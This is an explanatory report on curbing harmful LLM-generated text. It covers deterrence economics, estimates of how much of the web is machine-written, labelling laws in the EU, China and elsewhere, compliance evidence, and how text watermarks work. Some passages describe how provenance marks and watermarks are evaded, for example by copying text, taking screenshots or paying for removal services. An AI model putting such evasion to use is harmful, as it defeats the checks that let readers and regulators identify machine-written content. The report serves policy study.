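# Law, economic pressure and social stigma as limits on the harmful spread of LLM-generated content

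## The problem and the means of limiting it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on large amounts of text to write new text on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on an LLM, to the public in November 2022, and businesses, students, marketers and swindlers soon began using such systems to produce writing that readers often cannot tell from a person's. Much of this writing is useful, but some of it consists of fake reviews, propaganda, citations of works that do not exist, or pages made only to attract search traffic. Governments, platforms and professions have tried to limit such harmful content with labelling rules, bans, lawsuits, withheld payments and disapproval. Generated content here means text, images, audio or video produced wholly or largely by an AI model, but text is the main concern.

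The underlying change is that text has become much cheaper to produce. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by a marketing firm, puts the cost of having people write content at hundreds of dollars. Suppose a model costs ten dollars per million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill. A thousand-word article is roughly 1,300 tokens, so generating it costs a little over a cent. Reading it still takes about four minutes, worth two dollars at a wage of thirty dollars an hour, and checking its facts takes longer. Most of the cost of a text has therefore shifted from the writer to the reader. Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it.

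### Three harms

Deception occurs when the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system to produce and publish content, knows that the content is false or that its supposed author does not exist. Examples include fake reviews, propaganda and impersonation. A 2023 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes an elderly couple who paid scammers 21,000 Canadian dollars because they believed their son urgently needed money for legal fees. Such scammers clone a relative's voice, and a minute of recorded speech can be enough to do so. Text can be used in the same way. For the same essay, GPT-4 wrote a persuasive phishing email using only the target's name and the fact that he was a researcher.

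People can spread falsehoods through carelessness, without intending to deceive. In June 2023 a court sanctioned New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers wanted real precedents but did not check that the cases existed. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by LLMs, Jones and Bergen (2024) attribute such errors to users expecting accuracy from models whose output is only loosely connected to the facts.

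Flooding can do harm even when the content contains no lies or mistakes. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories because machine-written ones were arriving faster than its editors could sort them out. A single bad story does almost no damage, but hundreds of them took up the editors' time and temporarily shut out the writers whose work the magazine wanted.

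### From provider to reader

When a hotel owner asks a chatbot for two hundred glowing reviews, the provider, the company that makes the AI system available, has the earliest chance to act. Appel (2024) observes in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that chatbot companies tend to moderate output before the user sees it, and mostly out of sight, whereas social networks tend to act only after a post has gone up. A provider can close the customer's account, add a machine-readable mark that lets software detect the text's AI origin, or train its model to refuse the request. An owner can avoid most of these measures by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement.

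The owner, as deployer, then decides whether to post the reviews and whether to admit where they came from. The next actor is the platform, a service that distributes what others upload, in this case a booking site. It can ask for proof of a stay, cap the number of reviews per account, rank suspicious ones lower or delete them. Finally, the traveller can only discount what she reads.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, describe the same chain for propaganda. A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way of distributing the output and an audience that will believe it, and each of these is a place to intervene. They found no single intervention that would suffice. Part of the difficulty is that the provider sees the request but loses track of the text, while the platform sees only the account that posts it.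 Goldstein and colleagues expect that social media companies will therefore struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model at all unless AI developers help them.

### Four constraints and one calculation

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), sorted the forces that regulate behaviour into law, markets, norms and architecture, meaning the built or programmed environment. All four constrain the hotel owner. Consumer law threatens a fine. The market determines what a fake review costs and earns. Other hoteliers may despise a colleague who cheats, and a booking site that accepts reviews only from paying guests makes most of the fraud impossible. Such technical design works immediately, even against people who have never heard of the rule, while fines and contempt mostly come afterwards. Law can also work through the other three, for example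 when labelling duties require providers to change how they build their systems.

To compare such different measures it helps to have a common unit, and the economics of crime supplies one. Gary Becker, in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968), treated the offender as someone who weighs an expected gain against an expected punishment. In a simplified version for generated content, misuse pays when

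*g* > *c* + *q*(*F* + *S*)

where *g* is the gain per item, *c* the cost of making and placing it, *q* the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *S* the loss of standing. The deployer pays *c* every time but suffers *F* and *S* only in the share *q* of cases that come to light. This form assumes that the deployer is indifferent to risk and keeps the gain even after discovery. If the platform deletes a review before anyone reads it, *g* itself shrinks.

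Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fake review brings the hotel three dollars in extra bookings. If a human writer charges five dollars, the fraud loses money even without policing. If *c* falls to ten cents, most of it for the account that posts the review, deterrence requires *q*(*F* + *S*) to reach 2.90 dollars. If one fake in twenty is detected, a combined loss of 58 dollars is enough, but if only one in a thousand is detected, the loss must be 2,900 dollars. LLMs may also lower *q*. Investigators often uncover propaganda campaigns because the same passages appear under many names, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, and a model can word every message differently.

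The calculation applies differently to the three harms. It fits deceivers best, although one who uses throwaway accounts has almost no standing to lose. For the careless lawyer, *g* is the time saved by not checking and *S* is large, so the likely error is underestimating *q*. Filler often breaks no rule, in which case *F* is zero, an anonymous publisher's *S* is close to zero, and only measures that change *g* or *c* have much effect, as with email spam. The inequality omits the reader's four minutes, which is why a text can benefit its deployer and still leave everyone else worse off.

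| Lever | Constraint it draws on | Term it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling duties, marks and detectors | Law, design | Raises *q*; may lower *g* if readers discount labelled text |
| Bans and fines | Law | Raises *F* |
| Liability | Law | Raises *F* for deployers; may raise *c* if providers grow stricter |
| Lost payouts, lower ranking | Markets, design | Lowers *g* |
| Fees, posting limits, identity checks | Markets, design | Raises *c*; identity checks also raise *q* |
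| Stigma | Norms | Raises *S* |
| Professional discipline | Norms, law | Raises *F* and *S* |

### How much text is machine-written

The most careful estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web. The non-profit archive Common Crawl took the snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last one, an estimated 23.6% of pages (95% interval 22.9 to 24.4%) contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

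Such figures rest on detectors, programs that estimate whether content was generated, and detectors produce both false alarms and misses. The main detector in this study, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web held almost no machine-written text. It also missed 28% of the fully generated English texts in one standard test collection. If the false-alarm rate *f* and the hit rate *s* are known, one can calculate the true share from the flagged share *r* as (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For example, if a detector with those two error rates flags 25% of pages, the true share is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more complex model based on the same principle, with a second detector for English pages and false-alarm rates that vary by language, length and type of site.

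The narrow interval somewhat overstates the estimate's precision. It assumes that the detectors' accuracy shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of the model that keep this assumption and let the share change over time give estimates of 22.3 to 24.2%. When the researchers let the false-alarm rate vary from month to month in a smaller pilot, the estimates ranged from 9 to 22%, because a rise in flags could then be explained by a worsening detector. The pilot data were not enough to distinguish between the two versions. It is hard to doubt that the share has risen a great deal, but its present level is less certain.

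The text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, and at 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu. Their sample leaves out anything behind a login and any page with fewer than 500 characters of text, so it misses most social media posts and stand-alone reviews, where a good deal of the deception takes place. The only figures for platforms are scattered and older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites detector-based estimates of roughly 40% for contributions on Medium and Quora and over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles.

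Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a much lower estimate in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 10%. They did not correct for AI text that the detector missed, and they included pages that Visokay and colleagues would have excluded for having too little text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag 13 to 19% of a comparable set of pages, which narrows the gap. Including old pages also lowers the figure. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, though the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, cautions that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

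Other counts of new material are as high or higher. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classed about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, using English text from the Internet Archive. Graphite puts the figure at 50% for new English-language articles in early 2026, averaging the results of three detectors on 55,400 articles. Its error rates are below 2%, but it measured how often AI articles went undetected only on unedited model output. It also counted only pages with markup that identifies them as articles to search engines, which probably over-represents commercial publishers.

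Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of articles has been flat since early 2025, while the share of all pages has risen faster. Both findings can be right if the recent growth is in pages that Graphite doesn't count as articles. Visokay and colleagues trace about four-fifths of the increase to the least-linked sites, which include those of dog-walking services, roofing contractors and pizza restaurants. All of these measures are well below a 2022 Europol forecast, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

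### The case that the harm is overstated

Page counts do not measure damage, for which the evidence is weaker. In monthly samples of new websites, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relation between the AI share and the frequency of false statements (a correlation of −0.19, *p* = 0.27), although 75% of the American adults they surveyed believed they were meeting more falsehoods. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It did find that AI-written sites resembled one another in meaning 33% more than other sites did, so the problem looks more like a flood of similar content than a collapse of accuracy.

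The Knight essay argues that cheap text might matter less than it seems, because spreading disinformation costs far more than making it and generative AI does not reduce the cost of spreading it. In the calculation, *c* includes both costs, and only the cost of making disinformation has collapsed. The essay's example is a generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The image was crude, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. It spread because a Twitter account with a blue check mark posted it and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers retweeted it. The essay also plays down the threat of AI-written phishing, since filters look at the sender and at the link or attachment, which new wording does not disguise.

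The distribution of machine-written pages somewhat supports this. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most-linked domains are machine-written, compared with 27.5% on the least-linked, so a reader who follows links will see fewer of them than a page count implies. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT, and suspects that they draw less traffic, though it has not measured this.

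The argument is weakest where distribution takes no effort. A voice scam, as the essay acknowledges, needs only one listener. Editors and judges have to deal with whatever they receive, so a bad submission or brief is guaranteed an audience. Distribution can also become easier. Goldstein and colleagues foresaw chatbots that try to influence people one at a time in live conversation, where writing a message also delivers it. It is unclear whether such messages would persuade anyone. Jones and Bergen leave open that LLMs may be no more persuasive than the best human propagandists, or that output for opposing sides may cancel out.

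In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) argues for regulatory restraint because readers have other sources. Chatbots compete with one another and with newspapers, search engines and other outlets. He argues that this competition can correct much misinformation, bias and harmful content without prohibitions or licences, which would weaken it. The New York case partly supports him, because anyone with access to a legal database could establish that the cited cases did not exist, but the court and the other side had to spend time checking. The couple who received the urgent phone call consulted no other source before they paid, and flooding makes other sources harder to find. Zhang does not rely on competition alone. He also wants proportionate rules for privacy and copyright, and he favours well-designed requirements for transparency, traceability and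 audits because they help competition work.

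## What labelling laws require and how far they are obeyed

Labelling laws are meant to tell readers and platforms when a machine wrote a text, so that readers can decide how much trust and time to give it and platforms can treat it differently. The laws use machine-readable marks and labels that people can see or hear. A provider can mark everything its system produces, but only the deployer knows where a text will appear and who will read it. EU law therefore requires the provider to add the mark and the deployer to add the label. Lawmakers disagree more about platforms. The European Union leaves them almost entirely out of its labelling rules, while China makes them check what their users upload.

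### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, have applied since 2 August 2026. They cover companies outside the EU if people inside it use the output. Providers must build chatbots and AI agents so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark.

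Deployers must add a visible label to deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition excludes text, but deployers must also label generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

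The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, give examples of what this covers. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it. Matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer safety, finance and science. A newspaper's machine-written summary of an article about a town council decision therefore needs a label, as do machine-altered passages in a lifestyle article on diets and disease. A fantasy novel does not need one, and neither does a product description unless it makes claims about something like health or sustainability.

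Most of the harmful texts in the previous section fall outside this rule. A phishing email is private correspondence, and the New York lawyers submitted their brief to a court rather than publishing it to inform the public. The stories that swamped *Clarkesworld* were fiction. A fake hotel review is published, but the quality of one hotel is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest. Among the filler, the rule covers an unreviewed article on medical treatments but probably not a roofing contractor's web page. The provider's duty to mark is much wider, because it has no public-interest test.

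According to the European Commission, the labelling duty also does not apply to people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media, although the AI provider must still mark the files. Someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional and must label them. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers, so the duty does not apply to them either. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not penalise platforms that remove them. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries.

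Article 50 does not exempt open-source systems, but it applies only to finished systems, so a developer who only releases an open-weight model does not have to mark anything. A business that builds its own system around such a model can become a provider itself. A hotel owner who generated fake reviews this way would then have a legal duty to mark them as machine-made, but a fraudster would probably ignore it.

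### The exemption for reviewed text

The exemption for reviewed text determines how much of the press and the commercial web must label its content. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, including at least the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or an edit by a second AI system is not enough. If a model changes the substance after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. A person or organisation must also bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out easily who that is. A research centre's blog qualifies if colleagues have reviewed it, but an unchecked, self-published, machine-written book on climate change does not.

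Carelessness causes much of the harm, so it makes sense for the exemption to reward publishers for the checking that the New York lawyers skipped. A publisher that wants to avoid a label has to pay a human reader, which moves some of the work of verification from the audience back to the deployer.

It is hard to check whether a particular text was reviewed. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the code of practice accompanying Article 50 requires deployers to name the responsible person and document how they organise reviews, but expressly does not require a record of each review. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). An inspector who asks about an unlabelled article may therefore find a sound written policy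 but no evidence that anyone followed it for that article.

Readers have even less information, because they cannot tell why a page is unlabelled. A person may have written it, an editor may have checked the machine-written text, the text may fall outside the public-interest rule, or the publisher may be breaking the law. Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written therefore cannot show how many publishers are breaking the law.

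### The code of practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, partly clarifies how good the marks must be. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have judged it adequate, so a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies.

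The code asks for at least two layers of marking on most content. One usual layer is metadata, which Freshfields explains must carry a digital signature and a time stamp. Another is a watermark, a mark embedded in the content itself. Free-form text needs only one layer because it cannot carry metadata. Providers need to watermark only text longer than 200 tokens, since the watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words and takes some length to detect.

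The threshold for requiring a watermark is about 150 words. Many hotel reviews are shorter, and so are most text messages and social media posts. If a hotel owner asks an LLM for two hundred reviews at once, the whole answer is long enough to need a watermark, but each review posted on its own may contain too little of the watermark's pattern to be detected.

A watermark also helps only people who can read it. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, notes that fact checkers now have to upload an image by hand to each provider's system to see whether it came from that provider. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a public signpost in the content that indicates which tool to use. Detection must in principle be free, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may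 charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run.

The code sets no minimum score that a company's marks must reach in testing. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that companies will at first test their marks with their own methods because there are no accepted benchmarks. She also expects much to depend on how national authorities interpret the rules. Two companies could follow the code in good faith and end up with watermarks that survive very different amounts of editing.

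Labelling duties and the duty to disclose chatbots began on 2 August 2026 for everyone. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so the marking duty has applied to most well-known chatbots for only a few days. Old publications do not have to be labelled, but a text generated before August and published afterwards does if it falls under the public-interest rule.

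### Fines and signatories

The fine for a breach can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for those built into very large platforms or search engines, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone can lodge a complaint.

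In the earlier calculation, both the chance of being caught (*q*) and the fine (*F*) are large for a big provider and small for an obscure publisher. A content farm, a business that publishes filler for advertising income, faces a maximum fine of 3,000 euros if its turnover is 100,000 euros a year. If labels would cost it more than that in lost readers and advertisers, the owner would do better to leave them off and pay the fine, even if detection were certain. Only repeated fines or an order to change its practices would alter that. A provider with a turnover of ten billion euros faces a maximum fine of 300 million, and it is also much more likely to be caught, because an inspector can generate a few texts and test them for the mark.

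The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, and many small agencies and consultancies. xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek are not on the November list.

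The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* states that refusing to sign is not a breach, though authorities may send non-signatories more requests for information. Companies that sign only promise to follow the code, and some have begun to explain how they will do so. Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text written by its model Claude, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The code will be of little use against publishers who intend to deceive, since they have no reason to sign.

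### China's labelling Measures

China has had labelling rules for synthetic audio and video since January 2020 and extended them to text in 2023. The current version, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025 with a compulsory technical standard. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes who has to do what.

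Suppose someone asks the chatbot Doubao for a travel story and posts it on Rednote, a social network also known as Xiaohongshu. Doubao's provider must embed metadata in any file the chatbot produces, giving the provider's name or code and an identification number for the content. The provider must also label the content visibly if it could confuse the public. The app store that offers Doubao must ask whether the app generates content and check its labelling documents. The person who posts the story must declare that AI made it, and Rednote must provide a way to do so.

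Rednote must then label the post as AI-generated if it finds the metadata. If there is no metadata but the user has declared the use of AI, Rednote must still add a notice. If there is neither, but its own systems find traces of machine generation, it must label the post as suspected AI content. The Measures do not exempt text that an editor has reviewed.

Article 9 of the rules lets a user ask for content without the visible label, for instance to use it in professional artwork, but the hidden metadata has to stay. The provider may agree if a user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months.

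China's labelling scheme is easy to evade for text. Yu Yonghe heads the technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, he explained that the regulator considered digital watermarks too complex for most small and medium-sized platforms and settled for metadata with visible labels. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, modelled on the trademark sign. But someone who copies a paragraph out of a chat window leaves the file's metadata behind and can easily delete the corner label. The system then depends on the user's honesty and the platform's ability to guess that the text is AI-generated.

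Accounts of the platforms' duty also differ. Qian writes that platforms must actively detect AI content, whereas Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory, given what platforms can recognise. The two accounts can largely be reconciled, because a platform must check for metadata and label what it finds suspicious, but no binding rule sets how thoroughly it must check or how often it may be wrong. A platform with a poor detector could therefore meet its duties while missing most of the unmarked content.

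The Measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws. Platforms also discipline their users. Rednote warns that it will restrict the distribution of unlabelled AI content and may suspend repeat offenders.

### California, South Korea and India

Other labelling laws cover less ground, and two of the three in the table leave out text altogether.

| Law | Is text covered? | Who has duties | Penalty | Start date |
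|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | No, only images, video and audio | Providers with more than a million monthly users; later also large platforms and makers of cameras and recorders | 5,000 dollars per violation, with each day counted separately | 2 August 2026 for providers, 1 January 2027 for platforms, 1 January 2028 for device makers |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | Up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), after a grace period of at least a year | 22 January 2026 |
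| India: IT Rules, as amended in February 2026 | No, only audio, visual and audio-visual content | Services that let people create such content, and platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Loss of safe harbour, the rule that shields platforms from liability for users' posts | 20 February 2026 |

California's law requires providers of generative AI systems to mark images, video and audio, but not text, although its definition of such a system mentions text. A provider must offer a free detection tool, embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system creates, and give users the option of a visible one. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

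India's government narrowed its rules before adopting them. The October 2025 draft covered text and would have required visual labels to fill a tenth of the screen. The final rules apply to audio, visual and audio-visual content that looks authentic, and they drop the size requirement. The largest social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the upload if it is synthetic. The same amendment cut the deadline for removing certain unlawful content to three hours. A large platform that breaks the rules could be sued or prosecuted over what its users post, which could make India's penalty the most serious of the three for such platforms.

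South Korea's labelling rules cover text, but they apply only to companies that offer generative services. Such a company must tell users in advance that the service uses generative AI and must label the output as AI-generated. The label can be one that people can see or, if the company notifies the user, a mark that only software can read. Someone who uses the service to write a blog or make a film has no duty under the Act, so a Korean hotel owner could remove the label and post the review without breaching this particular law.

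### How far people obey the rules in China

China provides the best test of labelling, since its current rules are older than the others and apply to everyone from the provider to the user. In the article of 2 February 2026 that Geopolitechs translated, Yu reported that providers such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months, and that platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili, Rednote and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million. Yu described these official figures as preliminary.

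Yu also cited a survey of internet users from one month after the start, in which 76.4% said they had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning and helped them recognise AI content. The secretariat of the national committee on cybersecurity standards, the same committee that had issued the technical guidance on how to label, conducted the survey. Yu does not say how many people responded or how they were chosen. The survey is decent evidence that labels became more common, but respondents could not report on AI content they failed to recognise.

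None of these figures is a compliance rate, which would be the number of correctly labelled items divided by the number that required a label. Nobody knows the second number. The 150 billion mostly measures how much people use chatbots. Once a provider's software adds labels automatically, every answer raises the count, even if the user never shares it. The count also leaves out providers that ignore the rules.

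The 220 million notices are more informative because they concern content that people posted. They average about 1.8 million a day over four months. Qian puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day, so even if every notice had gone on a video, only about 1.4% of uploads would have had one. The platforms could have labelled every AI-generated video if these made up 1% of uploads, but at most one in seven if they made up 10%. The comparison is rough, since Yu's figure comes from the major platforms and includes text and images, but it shows that the count means little unless the true share of AI content is known. Some notices will also have gone on human work, which raises the count and lowers the accuracy.

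Independent observers still found many unlabelled AI videos. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk came across them on Rednote in February 2026, after the regulator had first pressed platforms about unlabelled content. Qian found them on Rednote and WeChat's video channels in early June, after another campaign had begun. Unlabelled videos were therefore easy to find nine months after the rules took effect, but neither observer drew a random sample, so their findings cannot be used to estimate what share of AI videos lacked a label.

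The opposite error is common too. Rednote and Weibo users complain that the platforms flag posts they wrote themselves, particularly when they follow a popular template. Digital artists have had so much trouble with the notice "may contain AI" that some now livestream their work to prove that they made it. Again, the only evidence is complaints, not a measured error rate, and some of those who complain may well have used AI. Qian argues that the two kinds of error make each other worse. People whose own work is wrongly flagged look for ways to avoid detection, and the techniques they learn make detectors less accurate.

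Evasion takes little skill. A screenshot or a change of format can remove an image's metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible marks. Some AI companies even provide services that remove their own watermarks. Qian also cites a test in which commercial detectors identified 91% of fully generated images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered.

Commercial interests weaken the visible label even where nobody breaks the law. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina watermarks the output of free users but lets premium subscribers remove the watermark. This may be legal if ByteDance keeps the logs and the hidden metadata, because Article 9 permits output without a visible label on request. But a professional deceiver can easily afford a subscription. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which serves customers abroad, leaves out the watermark by default. Chinese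 users can reach it through a virtual private network and bring the videos back into the country.

Platforms do more when they have their own reasons to act. Rednote markets itself as a place for human connection, and from January to April 2026 it dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. Qian suspects that platforms whose income depends on traffic volume have less reason to be strict. If that is right, the rules work best where they coincide with a platform's business interests, and Rednote's figures reflect its own incentives more than the effect of the Measures.

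The state enforces mainly through campaigns. One removed 960,000 problematic items in two months, not all for missing labels, which is tiny compared with the number of daily uploads. Qian thinks the authorities do not aim for full compliance and step in when evasion exceeds what they consider tolerable. A campaign temporarily raises the chance of being caught and reminds companies that the regulator is watching. Qian's reading is plausible, but it would be hard to tell such a regulator from one that wants full compliance and cannot get it. Yu, for example, promised further inspections and a move from "basic implementation" to "comprehensive and standardized implementation".

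### Evidence from elsewhere

There is much less evidence about compliance outside China. As of early December 2026, no authority in the EU, California or South Korea appears to have published a compliance rate or announced a fine under these labelling duties. This is unsurprising, because the EU's grace period for marking has only just ended and South Korea has suspended its fines until at least January 2027.

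*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) is the nearest thing to a baseline, though it predates the duties. It examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Researchers could now repeat the study for Article 50, and extend it to text, by generating samples and running each provider's detector on them. They could also test platforms fairly easily by uploading known AI content, with and without its metadata, along with human work, and counting how many items of each kind receive a label.

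Compliance is hardest to check among deployers. To find out whether publishers label what Article 50 requires, an investigator would have to establish that a model wrote the text, that the text concerns a matter of public interest and that nobody reviewed it properly. A detector can help with the first, at the error rates described earlier. The last requires access to the publisher's files or staff, and the code does not require those files to contain a record of the review.

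## How machine-written text is marked and detected

EU law now requires providers to mark the text their systems produce, but a mark is useful only if it stays with the text and someone can read it. Programs that judge writing style don't need a mark, but they make more mistakes. Mark detectors and style detectors both give a probability, and working out how far to trust it takes some arithmetic.

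### Why text is harder to mark than images

When Claude creates an image file, it attaches a content credential, a cryptographically signed note in the file's metadata. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same open standard, C2PA, to record where an image came from. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but text copied out of a file loses it. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) therefore rates signed metadata as fully reliable but easily lost, and suggests it for sensitive documents such as AI-written medical records.

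A mark embedded in the content itself stays with it wherever it goes, and images are easier to mark unnoticed than text. A photograph of a million pixels holds three million colour values, and software can shift many of them slightly without anyone noticing. A 150-word hotel review has only about 200 tokens, all of them visible to the reader. Older methods of marking text altered it after it was written, for instance by swapping synonyms. They worked less well than current methods, which mark the text as the model generates it and can use information about which other words would have fitted.

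### A watermark step by step

The scheme that most later work builds on comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. An LLM writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and then drawing the next token at random, with high-scoring tokens more likely to come up. The watermark changes the scores just before the draw:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens of the text and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The split looks random and changes from word to word.
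2. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
3. It draws the next token as usual. A red token can still win if it is clearly the right word.
4. Later, a detector with the same key recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model.

Somebody who writes without the key will hit green tokens only as often as chance allows. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

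*z* = (*G* − *pT*) / √(*Tp*(1 − *p*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number of green ones, and *p* the green share expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a surplus or deficit that arises by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that a threshold of *z* > 4 would flag about three in 100,000 unmarked texts.

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green (*p* = 0.5) and that the bonus raises the green share to 65%. A text of 200 tokens then has about 130 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. A text of 25 tokens with the same green share averages 16.25 green tokens, compared with 12.5 expected by chance, so *z* is only 1.5. Roughly one unmarked text in fifteen scores that high by chance.

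With these numbers, *z* equals 0.3√*T*, so an average text passes the threshold of 4 at about 178 tokens. A rule like the EU code's 200-token threshold therefore makes sense, but detection improves gradually with length, with no jump at 200, because individual texts vary around the average. If each token is independently green with a probability of 65%, the detector catches about 0.2% of marked texts at 25 tokens, 59% at 200 and 98% at 400.

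A larger bonus would make shorter marked texts detectable. In Puccetti's example, a text with 72 green tokens out of 100 has a *z* of 4.4, while an unmarked passage with 51 out of 91 scores 1.15. But a larger bonus also pushes the wording further from what the model would otherwise have written.

The formula also assumes that tokens are independent of one another, which is not quite true. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the *z*-score produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. Some text also leaves little choice of words. Anthropic points out that only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so a watermark cannot influence the choice there. Computer code and mathematics have many such places.

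### What is in use in 2026

Google put a watermark called SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024. Its researchers believed this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Anthropic uses a version of it. SynthID-Text replaces the bonus with a small tournament. In a three-round version, the model draws eight candidate tokens using its ordinary probabilities, and the key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties settled at random, leaving four candidates, then two, then one. The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in the text, which average about a half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

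In one configuration, SynthID-Text leaves the probability of any single answer unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested its public version on two open-weight models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random numbers did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but detection was barely better than guessing.

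OpenAI announced its own text watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company has been cautious about where it applies the mark and who may check for it.

| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products and text from its programming interface | No public tool for text |
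| Anthropic | Claude models old and new, worldwide | Approved bodies such as regulators, media and researchers, and some business customers |
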